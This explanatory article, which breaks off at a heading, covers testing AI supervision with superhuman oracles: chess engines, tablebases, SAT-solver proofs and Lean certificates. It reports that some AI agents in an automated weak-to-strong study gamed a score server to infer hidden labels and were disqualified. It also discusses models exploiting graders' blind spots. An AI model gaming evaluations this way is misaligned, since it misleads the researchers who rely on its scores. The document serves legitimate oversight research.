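# Superhuman chess engines, solvers and simulators as sources of correct answers for testing AI supervision

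## Testing supervision on questions people cannot judge

Superhuman chess engines, solvers and numerical simulators can supply correct answers for experiments on AI supervision, which means training and checking an AI system with feedback from people or weaker AI systems. Much of that feedback comes from people today. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. The method needs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Nobody reading it could reliably say whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run.

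Researchers have proposed various ways of training such systems, but the proposals are hard to test because human judgment cannot score a method meant to get good answers where human judgment fails. A model that has learned to exploit a blind spot the graders share scores as well as a model that is right, and perhaps better. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that on such tasks "human approval does not indicate correctness". They think training for approval makes the problem worse, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They also consider training on tasks people can supervise and relying on the good behavior to carry over to tasks people cannot. Researchers would then have to predict how well it carries over, since they cannot measure performance on the hard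 tasks directly.

Researchers can test supervision on questions that most people cannot judge by choosing tasks where an expert or a program can supply the answer. In a difficult chess position, for example, a strong engine can usually identify the best move when most people cannot. Researchers can train a model under weak supervision without the engine, then use the engine only to grade the results.

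### Supervisor, student and oracle

The experiment has three roles. The *supervisor* is the weaker person or model that provides the training labels. The *student* is the stronger model that learns from those labels and then takes the test. The *oracle* is a narrow system, better than people at the task, whose answers count as the correct labels. Burns and colleagues laid out the steps, using the labels of existing datasets where an oracle would stand:

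1. Pick a supervisor that does the task better than chance but not well. Theirs was usually a small language model that they had trained on some correct labels.
2. Have the supervisor label a fresh set of items, mistakes included.
3. Train the student on the supervisor's labels and nothing else.
4. Train a second copy of the student on correct labels, for comparison. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.
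5. Give all three models test items that none of them has seen, and score the answers against the correct labels.

Correct labels are used before scoring to make the supervisor and the ceiling, but they need to stay hidden from the student, and from whoever is tuning its training, until the scoring. This is hard because even limited use of the labels can affect the result. When Burns and colleagues used the correct labels only to decide when to stop training, the student's measured gain on language tasks was 15 percentage points higher than when they trained it to the end.

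A score can leak the labels too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues assigned nine AI agents to invent better training methods for step 3. The researchers removed every correct label from the agents' workspaces and kept the labels on a remote server that returned only a score. Some agents flipped their answer to a single test item and inferred the correct label from whether the score rose or fell. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's account of the same study, reports that the researchers detected such hacks and disqualified the entries. Wen and colleagues recommend testing any new method on entirely fresh datasets. In principle, an oracle makes this easy because it can label new items on demand.

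*Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when a student trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than that supervisor. Training pushes the student to reproduce the labels, including their errors, so it is not obvious that this should ever happen. It may be possible because a strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and the weak labels only need to show it which task to do. How well this works depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. When Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's errors with random ones at the same rate, the student could not predict them and became much more accurate than its labels. The student gained essentially nothing when they made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into each question.

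In easy-to-hard generalization, by contrast, a model trained only on easy, reliably labeled problems also solves harder ones. The training labels are correct but stop at a certain level of difficulty. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) presents this as the more natural picture of human oversight, in which people supervise easy tasks well but cannot supervise hard ones. However, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had done on them, and found that training on only easy or only hard questions did not consistently improve performance across the whole range. Real supervision probably combines wrong labels with a lack of hard examples, because people's labels get less reliable as questions get harder. Testing the two problems separately shows whether a student failed because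 it copied mistakes or because it never saw anything difficult.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure of success in weak-to-strong experiments is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the accuracy gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels that weak supervision closes:

PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

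Weak accuracy is the supervisor's accuracy, and weak-to-strong accuracy is the student's accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels. Suppose the supervisor gets 40 percent of the test items right, the student 55 percent and the ceiling model 70 percent. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

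Because PGR is a fraction of a gap, the model with the higher PGR is not always the more accurate one. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy, to supervise two stronger vision models. The weaker student reached 60.7 percent against a ceiling of 63.7, a PGR of 0.58. The stronger one reached 64.2 percent, but its ceiling was 74.9, so its PGR was only 0.42. PGR is also sensitive to noise when the gap is narrow. With a supervisor at 68 percent and a ceiling at 70, a one-point change in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 0.5. A PGR is therefore best read alongside the three accuracies used to calculate it. The ceiling is also only the accuracy that a particular student reaches when trained on correct labels, so in the 40-55-70 example a student at the ceiling would still get 30 percent of the answers wrong.

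Reported values of performance gap recovered (PGR) vary widely. When Burns and colleagues used a supervisor at about GPT-2's level to train GPT-4, they typically recovered around half the gap on language tasks. They recovered only about a tenth when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and had mixed results on chess puzzles. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reports results on a similar preference task with much smaller models. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, while their AI agents reached 0.97 in five days. However, when the team tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. A high PGR with one set of models and one dataset therefore does not establish that a method will work as well on others.

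### From expert graders to machine graders

The idea of practicing on existing models goes back to 2021, when Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers try to align "narrowly superhuman" models, meaning models with the potential to outdo some sizable group of people at one task. GPT-3, for instance, had been trained on a vast amount of medical text and might have been able to give better health advice than strangers on an internet forum, but it tended to imitate the strangers. Cotra suggested *sandwiching* such a model between a less able group of people, who supervise it, and a more able group, who score how well the supervision worked. For example, people who cannot program might train a coding model, and software engineers would evaluate the result.

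Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a first, simplified sandwiching experiment at Anthropic. Non-experts answered difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot that they could question freely. They beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The setup was fragile, though, because each task had only five participants, and in both tasks one of the five scored higher unaided than the model's best result, so the researchers left that person out.

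Later work has made the gains look less promising. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer the factual questions correctly when they talked with the chatbot for longer. Part of the gains could have come from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise going with the chatbot's. That strategy helps only while people know things the model does not, which becomes rarer as models improve.

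Sandwiching has a more basic limit on questions beyond human judgment, because its graders are human experts. Bowman and colleagues call the experts' evaluation an "upper bound" on the quality of supervision available, and *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the expert in the same way. Suppose experts write the answer key and get 10 percent of it wrong. A student that is always right then scores 90 percent, while a student that gives the same answers as the experts, including their mistakes, scores 100 percent. The test can show that a student has reached expert level but not that it has surpassed it, because every improvement on the experts' answers counts as an error. Replacing the experts with an existing dataset, as Bowman and colleagues did to simplify their experiment, does not help if people wrote the dataset's answers.

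Burns and colleagues kept the gap in ability but replaced the human supervisor with a small model that supervises a larger one. The small model stands for humanity and the large one for a future superhuman system. This makes experiments fast, and it works for any task with known answers. They acknowledge that the analogy does not fully hold, because superhuman tasks that people cannot evaluate will have no ground truth. They use correct labels only for scientific purposes. Most of their tasks were also ones that people can do.

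An oracle fills that hole by letting the answer key go beyond what experts could write. Three families of machine are candidates:

- Game engines combine search with an evaluation of positions, and label a chess or Go position with a best move or a score.
- Solvers and proof checkers work on formal problems: a SAT solver determines whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and a proof checker tests each step of a proof against fixed rules, so that some of these labels come with evidence that a simple program can verify.
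- Numerical simulators compute approximate solutions to the equations of a physical system, such as the flow of air over a wing.

Cotra set game-playing systems aside as objects of study because the rules of Go already supply a perfect training signal, win or loss. Nobody needs clever supervision to train a strong Go program. Using the engine as the examiner is different, because the experimenter deliberately withholds that signal from the student. Cotra's objection still has some force, however. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a range from *crisp*, where success is verifiable and experts agree, to *fuzzy*, where it is hard even to specify what a good answer is. Engines, solvers and simulators exist for crisp tasks, but the tasks that worry alignment researchers most are fuzzy.

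### Three conditions for a superhuman test

An experiment with labels from a superhuman engine tests supervision beyond human level only if three conditions are met, and each can fail while the others hold.

**The oracle must outperform people**, since otherwise a panel of experts would do as well. For games the evidence is plentiful, because engines and people can play each other. But Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people can judge an engine's play only from the results of whole games, and lack ground truth for individual moves. This matters because an experiment uses individual moves or evaluations as its labels.

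Using a chess engine as the answer key assumes that its answers are right, but an engine can win nearly every game and still misjudge some positions. Fluri and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any person, occasionally gives very different winning chances to a position and its mirror image, even when the rules make the two equivalent, so at least one of the evaluations must be wrong. Such errors cap the accuracy a test can measure, as errors in an answer key written by experts do, though the cap is higher for an engine. Even on puzzles, where one move usually stands out, *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) says only that the engine Stockfish, at the fairly deep search setting used there, can solve "most puzzles accurately".

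To test supervision on questions people cannot judge, both the questions and the student must be beyond human level. A flawless answer key does not make the questions hard. Burns and colleagues took their chess puzzles from the website Lichess, which treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the person and the puzzle and rates both, so the difficulty ratings come from human solvers. They counted a puzzle as hard if its rating was above 2000. Many people can solve such puzzles, so good players could have marked the answers even if an engine supplied the key.

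The same goes for the student. If it plays worse than a strong human, weak supervision is only improving skills that people can already check. Burns and colleagues suspect that this is the easier case. Their models had already been trained on a great deal of human-level work, so weak labels may only have had to bring out something familiar. That training would not have included superhuman skill. A model would have to acquire it in some other way, and it might be harder to draw out with weak supervision.

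## How chess and Go engines produce labels

Given a chess position, an engine returns a move and a score that estimates how well one side stands. An experimenter then converts this output into the label that counts as correct. Choices at either step can change the label. Lichess publishes 395 million positions that visitors' browsers have analyzed with the engine Stockfish, and its documentation shows three analyses of the same position, with White to move:

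| Moves the engine had to score | Positions searched | Depth | Best moves and their scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 207 million | 36 | Bishop to e4: +311 |
| 2 | 93 million | 34 | Bishop to e4: +292; bishop to g3: +277 |
| 3 | 162 million | 31 | Pawn to h6: +190; bishop to e4: +186; bishop to g3: +176 |

The scores are in centipawns, roughly hundredths of a pawn, and positive numbers favor White. Depth is how far ahead the search nominally reached, counted in half-moves (one move by one player). An experimenter who uses the best move as the label would get the bishop move from two of these analyses and a pawn move from the other. Lichess recommends taking the deepest analysis, which here gives the bishop move.

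### How an engine searches

Stockfish tries White's moves, then Black's replies, then White's answers to those, and evaluates the positions at the end of each sequence. It then works back to the current position, keeping the highest score wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is to move. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, the program runs this search to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on until it reaches its limit. A small neural network evaluates each position in less than a microsecond.

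Alpha-beta search skips replies that cannot affect the result. Suppose one White move guarantees a score of at least +50, and Black has a reply to a second White move that holds White to +20. The second move is already worse, so the program can skip Black's other replies to it. This shortcut is safe, but Stockfish also drops or shortens lines that merely look unpromising. At depth 50 it considers about 1.5 moves per turn on average, out of the 20 to 40 available in a typical position. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the program therefore misses some short checkmates that a plain search would find at a lower depth.

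Leela Chess Zero follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero has one neural network that outputs both a *policy*, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a *value*, which estimates the result of the game. The program trains this network on games it plays against itself.

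These outputs guide a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations by simulating many lines of play. Each simulation favors moves that have a high probability, have led to good values so far and have had few visits. When the search ends, the program can play the move with the most visits. In a 100-game chess match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and did not lose a game.

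KataGo, an open-source Go engine, also combines a policy and value network with tree search. Games of Go normally end in a win or a loss, so a value converts directly into a probability of winning. Chess also has draws, and Leela's current network gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that this network has helped Leela beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. Leela and Stockfish are similar in strength but search in different ways, so experimenters can compare their labels.

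The answer from any of these engines depends on the *search budget*, meaning how many positions the engine examines or how long it runs. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, labeled positions from 10 million Lichess games by running Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move, which took about 1.5 seconds per position. When Stockfish instead searched each position as a whole for 1.5 seconds, its Lichess rating against other programs rose from 2713 to 2940. With that gap, the stronger version should take nearly 80 percent of the points in a match between the two. The two settings performed almost equally on 10,000 puzzles, scoring 99.8 and 100 percent.

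Stockfish's FAQ recommends asking the engine for only one move, because scoring alternatives leaves less computation for finding the best one. But experimenters often need those alternatives, since they cannot tell whether a move is clearly best without a score for the second-best move.

### What a centipawn score means

A centipawn originally meant an advantage worth a hundredth of a pawn. Stockfish's developers have since tied the scale to the results of games the engine plays against itself. A score of +100 now means a 50 percent chance of winning such a game, and a score of 0 means an almost certain draw.

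They made the change because the old scale kept drifting. According to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), the score that corresponded to a 50 percent chance of winning rose from 113 in June 2020 to 167 in July 2022. The scale still needs adjusting. In NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), an update turns a score of 78 into roughly 100. After that update, a fixed cutoff of +200 would admit positions that used to score only about +156.

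Rescaling may account for much of the disagreement among the three Lichess analyses. Dividing 311 by 1.67 gives 186, the bishop move's score when the engine had to score three moves. Lichess collects results from various versions of Stockfish, and the records do not include a version number, so the effect of the version cannot be separated from that of the search.

Lichess converts centipawns into winning chances with a formula of its own, which it gives in its explanation of its Lichess accuracy score:

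Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

This simplifies to 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)), the form Ruoss and colleagues used for their labels. It gives 50 percent at a score of 0, 59 percent at +100 and 90 percent at +600. Lichess based the curve on games between players rated 2300, who are strong but far below engine level. Stockfish playing itself from a score of 0 would almost always draw, so the result is best read as an expected score in human games, with a draw counting as half a win.

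### From score to label

The simplest label is the engine's best move. How informative it is depends on the gap between that move and the next-best one. Suppose the top two moves score +150 and +140 centipawns. Lichess's formula turns these into winning chances of 63.5 and 62.6 percent. A slightly longer search could easily reverse the order, and a student that plays the second move loses almost nothing. If the top two moves instead score +600 and +20, the chances are 90 and 52 percent, and the best move would stay the same even if either score were off by a full pawn.

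When two moves nearly tie, it is also unclear whether the second is a mistake at all. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) notes that an engine may score one move above another even when both lead to the same result with best play, which makes it hard to call the lower-scoring move an error. Forced checkmates create exact ties. Ruoss and colleagues gave every move that leads to a forced mate a winning chance of 100 percent and chose arbitrarily among tied moves. Their best-move label could therefore mark a winning move as wrong when another winning move was chosen as the best.

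Experimenters can avoid some of this by giving partial credit. Lichess's accuracy formula does so by comparing the winning chances before and after a move:

Accuracy% = 103.1668 × exp(−0.04354 × loss in Win%) − 3.1669

If the best move scores +150, a student that plays a move that scores +140 gets an accuracy of 96 percent. If the best move scores +600, a student that plays a move that scores +20 gets 16 percent.

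An experimenter can use thresholds to turn the score into a category, for example by labelling a position a win for White above some score, a loss below another and a draw in between. In *ChessQA*, a set of chess questions for language models, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) ask the model to choose an evaluation from options such as −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400. They take the correct answer from the deepest analysis Lichess has for the position. Categories remove the need to rank near-equal moves, but labels for positions close to a boundary remain unstable. In the Lichess example, +311 is closest to the 400 option and +190 to the 200 option, so the correct answer depends on which analysis supplied the score.

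### Tablebases

Exact labels exist for positions with few pieces. With best play on both sides, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. For most positions, no computer can work out which, but programs have solved every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and stored the results in *tablebases*.

Instead of searching forward from a position, the programs work backward:

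1. List every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces and mark those that are already checkmate or stalemate.
2. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The positions left over are draws.

Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the programs solve the smaller sets first.

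Anderson and colleagues used a six-piece tablebase to label human moves. They counted a move as a blunder only if it worsened the result under perfect play, for instance by turning a win into a draw. All moves that preserve the result count as equally correct, so near-ties are no longer a problem. The questions can still be hard, since even the best players in the world make a noticeable number of errors in these positions.

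The seven-piece Syzygy tablebases cover about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof's Lichess announcement, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. One kind of table stores whether a position is won, drawn or lost, and another stores how many half-moves it takes to reach a winning capture, a winning pawn move or checkmate.

The fifty-move rule makes the second kind of table necessary. It lets a player claim a draw if each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In the longest seven-piece win, Black can hold out for 517 moves by each side before White makes a winning capture, so the position is a win if the rule is ignored and a draw if it applies. Under the rule, the result can also depend on how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. A position that is winning just after a capture may be a draw if the same arrangement occurs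 45 moves later. Lichess's evaluation records leave out this move count, so users cannot distinguish these cases from the records alone. Anderson and colleagues judged the effect on their own data to be negligible, but it would arise more often in an experiment that selects long, difficult endgames.

Stockfish can consult tablebases during its search. Since version 16, when it finds a forced route into a winning tablebase position, it has reported a score of about +200 pawns, with 0.01 subtracted for each half-move needed to get there. A score of 199.50 therefore means that the winning tablebase position is 50 half-moves away. Such a score is nearly a proof of a win, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an ordinary evaluation showing a very large advantage.

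### How Lichess builds its puzzles

For positions with more than seven pieces, experimenters can avoid near-ties between moves by using only those where one move is clearly best. Lichess has collected about six million such positions as puzzles. Burns and colleagues, Ruoss and colleagues, and *ChessQA* all used puzzles from this collection.

To make its current puzzles, Lichess picked out interesting positions from 600 million games it had already analyzed. It analyzed these again with Stockfish, searching 40 million positions for each. That is 16 times the limit for the previous puzzle set, according to Lichess' announcement, *New Puzzles are here!* The whole process took more than 100 years of processor time.

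Lichess turns a position into a puzzle only if the solver has a single good move at each turn. Its test compares the winning chances after the best and second-best moves on a scale from −1 to 1, and requires a gap of 0.7, or 35 percentage points. The program then plays the best move and the opponent's top reply, and repeats the test for the solver's next move. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* and reimplemented it to train a puzzle-writing model. Moves that score +600 and +20 pass with a gap of 0.77, while moves that score +150 and +140 fail with a gap of 0.02. Even a move that scores +300 fails if the second-best move leaves the game level, because the gap is only 0.5.

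Forced mates have a separate rule. If the engine's main line ends in checkmate within 15 moves, the test checks that no other move also forces mate. Lichess makes an exception for the final move, where any move that gives checkmate should count as correct. A grader that accepts only the listed move would therefore mark some correct answers wrong. Each puzzle record also starts one move early, before the opponent's last move, so an experimenter who forgets to play that move first will test the student on the wrong position.

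Even with a looser threshold of 0.5, Feng and colleagues found that only about 4 percent of positions from ordinary Lichess games passed the filter. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, found that 95 percent of Lichess puzzles passed at the same threshold. Most of the positions the filter removes have several reasonable moves, including quiet positions where players maneuver for a small advantage. In those positions, the engine's first choice is most likely to change with its version or search budget. Puzzle labels are therefore more reliable than engine labels in general, and an engine's near-perfect score on puzzles is weak evidence of its accuracy on the positions the filter removes.

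The puzzles that remain are mostly short. According to the counts in Lichess' *Puzzle Themes*, about two-thirds of the puzzles categorized by length take the solver one or two moves, and only 8 percent take four or more. A student could do well on them by spotting tactics, without being able to judge a slow strategic position.

### Measuring difficulty beyond human level

Researchers testing supervision beyond human level also need to know which questions people cannot answer, and they cannot learn this from an engine's score. Lichess notes that Stockfish can assess whether a move is good but not how hard it is to find.

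Lichess rates the difficulty of its puzzles from people's attempts, using the Glicko-2 system. A puzzle's rating rises when someone fails to solve it and falls when someone succeeds. People made about three million attempts a day when the system launched, so the ratings of new puzzles could settle within days.

This works only if some people solve the puzzle. In the closely related Elo system, a person rated 400 points below a puzzle has about a 9 percent chance of solving it, and a person rated 1,200 points below has about a one in a thousand chance. If nobody has solved a puzzle, its record shows only that it was too hard for everyone who tried it. Two such puzzles might differ enormously in difficulty, but their records would not show which was harder. The hardest puzzle that Ruoss and colleagues used was rated 2867, so some people had presumably solved it.

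One alternative is to measure how much searching an engine needs. Feng and colleagues tested how well 14 search statistics picked out the positions with counterintuitive solutions from a curated set. The best was the *critical depth*, the depth at which Stockfish first finds the move it ends up choosing. It had an average precision of 0.74, where 1 would mean ranking every counterintuitive position above all the others. Measuring the same point by the number of positions searched gave 0.64, and measuring it by time gave 0.63.

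Selkee and colleagues combined critical depth with a penalty for captures, since capturing a piece is usually an obvious idea:

Score = 0.8 × (critical depth / 50) − 0.1 × (value of captured piece / 9)

A solution counted as counterintuitive if it scored above 0.1. A move that captures nothing passes with a critical depth of at least 7, while a move that captures a queen, worth 9 points, needs a depth of at least 13. Only 2.3 percent of the Lichess puzzles with a unique solution passed. For nearly all the others, Stockfish first found the answer at a depth of 12 or less, and often at 6 or less, so most Lichess puzzles are easy for the engine, whatever their human ratings.

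Critical depth has several weaknesses as a measure of difficulty:

- It depends on the engine. Stockfish skips so many moves that it can miss a short checkmate until it reaches a high depth, which would make an easy puzzle look hard. A new version may skip different moves.
- Near-ties distort it. If two moves score +150 and +140, the engine may switch between them late in the search even though the choice hardly matters. The measure is more meaningful for positions that have already passed an only-good-move test.
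- It assumes that the engine's final answer is right. If even the longest search misses the best move, which does happen, the engine may settle early on a wrong answer and the position will look easy.
- It matches human difficulty only loosely. On about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, Feng and colleagues' combined measures of counterintuitiveness, most of which included critical depth, had correlations of 0.33 to 0.37 with the puzzles' ratings.

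Researchers can also find hard puzzles by comparing a weak machine with a strong one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) uses a small network and a large Leela network for this, instead of human ratings. It keeps a puzzle only if the large network gives each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50 percent. This makes the answers more trustworthy, but it also removes any puzzle too hard for the large network, and the removed puzzles may include the most useful ones for a test at the top of the scale.

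A larger group of machines could replace the human solvers. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had language models set each other questions about the output of computer code, and ranked the models by how often they answered correctly. Engines with different search budgets could similarly attempt chess puzzles, and their results would give each puzzle a rating. However, that rating would reflect the abilities of the engines in the group. Gould and colleagues found that models could write questions that favored themselves, which suggests that a different group might rank the same questions differently.

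In tablebase positions, researchers can count how many legal moves are blunders. Anderson and colleagues found that people generally made more errors when more of the legal moves were blunders. When only one move was correct, errors became more common as the number of alternatives grew. The count comes from exact results and requires no human solvers, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to see why a move fails. A position with one correct move and thirty blunders may still be easy if the correct move is to recapture a piece.

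All of these machine scales can rank positions that no person has solved, but none of them shows that a position is too hard for people to solve. Strong players would have to try the position with plenty of time and fail to show that. The scales are most useful for choosing which positions to give those players.

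## Labels that come with a proof and labels taken on trust

Strong players who have failed to solve a position cannot check the engine's answer to it either, so an experimenter who uses that answer as a label is relying on the engine's record elsewhere. Such an answer is a *verdict*, meaning that it comes without proof and people have to trust the system that gave it. Other machines can supply a *certificate*, extra data that lets a simple program check the answer.

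An algebra contest for AI models, described on Reservoir, the package index for the Lean programming language, has used both kinds of label. The questions ask whether one equation implies another. In the first stage, models answered yes or no, so a lucky guess could score. The second stage rules this out by requiring a proof for a yes and a counterexample for a no, which a program checks. Suppose x = x∗y for every x and y, where ∗ is some unknown operation. Then x = x∗x, because y can be x. The reverse implication fails, as a small table for an operation on two elements, p and q, shows: p∗p = p, q∗q = q, p∗q = q and q∗p = p. Every element satisfies x = x∗x, but p is not equal to p∗q.

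Certificates matter most when no person can judge the answer, because they let people rely on a small checker instead of a large, capable system. To check the counterexample above, a program only has to look up entries in a table. A wrong counterexample would fail this check, so the system that searches for counterexamples doesn't have to be reliable.

The experimenter does not need an oracle when the student can submit its own certificate, which the checker can grade even if nobody knew the answer beforehand. Gould and colleagues give theorem proving in a formal language as an example of a task where answers are hard to generate automatically but trivial to verify. Such tasks did not suit their multiple-choice test because it needed the correct option in advance.

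### Checking a SAT solver's answers

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, list hardware verification, planning and scheduling among the practical problems that people translate into logical formulas and give to a SAT solver. The solver receives the formula as a list of *clauses*, each of which offers alternatives, at least one of which must be true. For example:

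1. a or b
2. not a or b
3. a or not b

Setting both a and b to true satisfies all three clauses. That assignment is the certificate, and anyone can check it by reading each clause once. The same check works for a formula with a million variables.

Now add a fourth clause:

4. not a or not b

The old assignment fails, and so do the other three possible ones. With two variables, a checker could simply try all four, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰. A proof can be much shorter. The classic method is *resolution*, which takes one clause that contains a variable and another that contains its negation, and combines whatever else the two clauses contain. Three steps are enough here:

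1. Clauses 1 and 2 give "b". If a is false, clause 1 requires b, and if a is true, clause 2 does.
2. Clauses 3 and 4 give "not b" in the same way.
3. "b" and "not b" leave an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

Modern solvers usually write their proofs in a more compact format called *DRAT* (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology). A DRAT proof is mainly a list of clauses that the solver added as it worked. The checker tests each added clause by assuming it is false and following the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. The proof for the four clauses above takes two lines. The first line is the clause "b", which passes because if b were false, clause 1 would force a to be true and clause 2 would then fail. The second line is the empty clause, which passes because b is now true, so clause 3 forces a to be true and clause 4 fails.

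DRAT also lets a solver add some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, as long as they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Solvers need such clauses to record some of their shortcuts. Other lines in the proof delete clauses that are no longer useful, which speeds up checking.

These proofs can still be enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers on the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The problem is whether every positive whole number can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same color. They found a coloring for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists up to 7,825. The coloring needs one bit per number, less than a kilobyte, but the DRAT proof that no coloring exists up to 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes. They also published a 68-gigabyte version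 from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof.

### Why solver competitions demand proofs

Solvers make mistakes. In *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers*, Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere (2010) tested solvers by *fuzzing*, which means feeding them large numbers of randomly generated inputs. They found crashes, assignments that did not satisfy the formula, and wrong answers about whether a formula was satisfiable.

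To detect a wrong answer, testers need to know the right one. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) built test formulas whose right answers they knew in advance. They merged two formulas known to be satisfiable into a new one that also had to be satisfiable, and merged unsatisfiable formulas into new unsatisfiable ones. They used these to test Z3 and CVC4, two leading solvers that extend SAT to arithmetic and text. In four months they found 45 confirmed bugs, 29 of which could lead to wrong answers.

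When a solver wrongly reports that a formula is satisfiable, checking the assignment reveals the error. Without a proof, a wrong report that a formula is unsatisfiable looks just like a correct one. In a competition, such an error might even help the solver by making it appear to have finished quickly. The organizers of the SAT Competition introduced tracks for solvers that write proofs of unsatisfiability, and later made these proofs compulsory in the main track.

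An experimenter who uses a SAT solver as an oracle must also choose between keeping a proof of each answer and taking the answer on trust. Selsam and colleagues trained a neural network on the yes-or-no answers of the solver MiniSat. Their formulas were small, so solver errors were unlikely, but for larger formulas it would make sense to keep the proofs.

### Proof assistants and the proofs of 2026

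A *proof assistant* such as Lean extends this kind of checking to mathematics in general. The user writes definitions, a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes the proofs as "untrusted". The kernel applies the same rules whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote the proof.

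In 2026 this design let people confirm answers they could not judge for themselves. On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximation methods.

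The Unique Games proof came with a Lean certificate, so experts could have confidence in it before they understood it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the manuscript "impossible to read" without AI help and described its central construction as "some alien craziness". The day after the release, people apparently understood almost none of the proofs.

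On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof was in Lean a day later. A certificate like this can establish that a theorem is true without giving anyone a usable explanation. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organize groups to work out what the new results mean.

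Open problems like these are in one way better than hard chess positions for testing supervision, because experts have already tried and failed to solve them. But each is good for only one test, because later models may see the proof in training once someone publishes it.

Many of OpenAI's 372 results had no certificate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent came with a complete one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the release's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean version, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Three papers are a small sample, but a sign error is the kind of mistake a kernel would catch.

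Checking a proof can take a lot of computing power even when the kernel is small. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at it, his own computer ran out of memory. He could check that the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Which game labels have certificates

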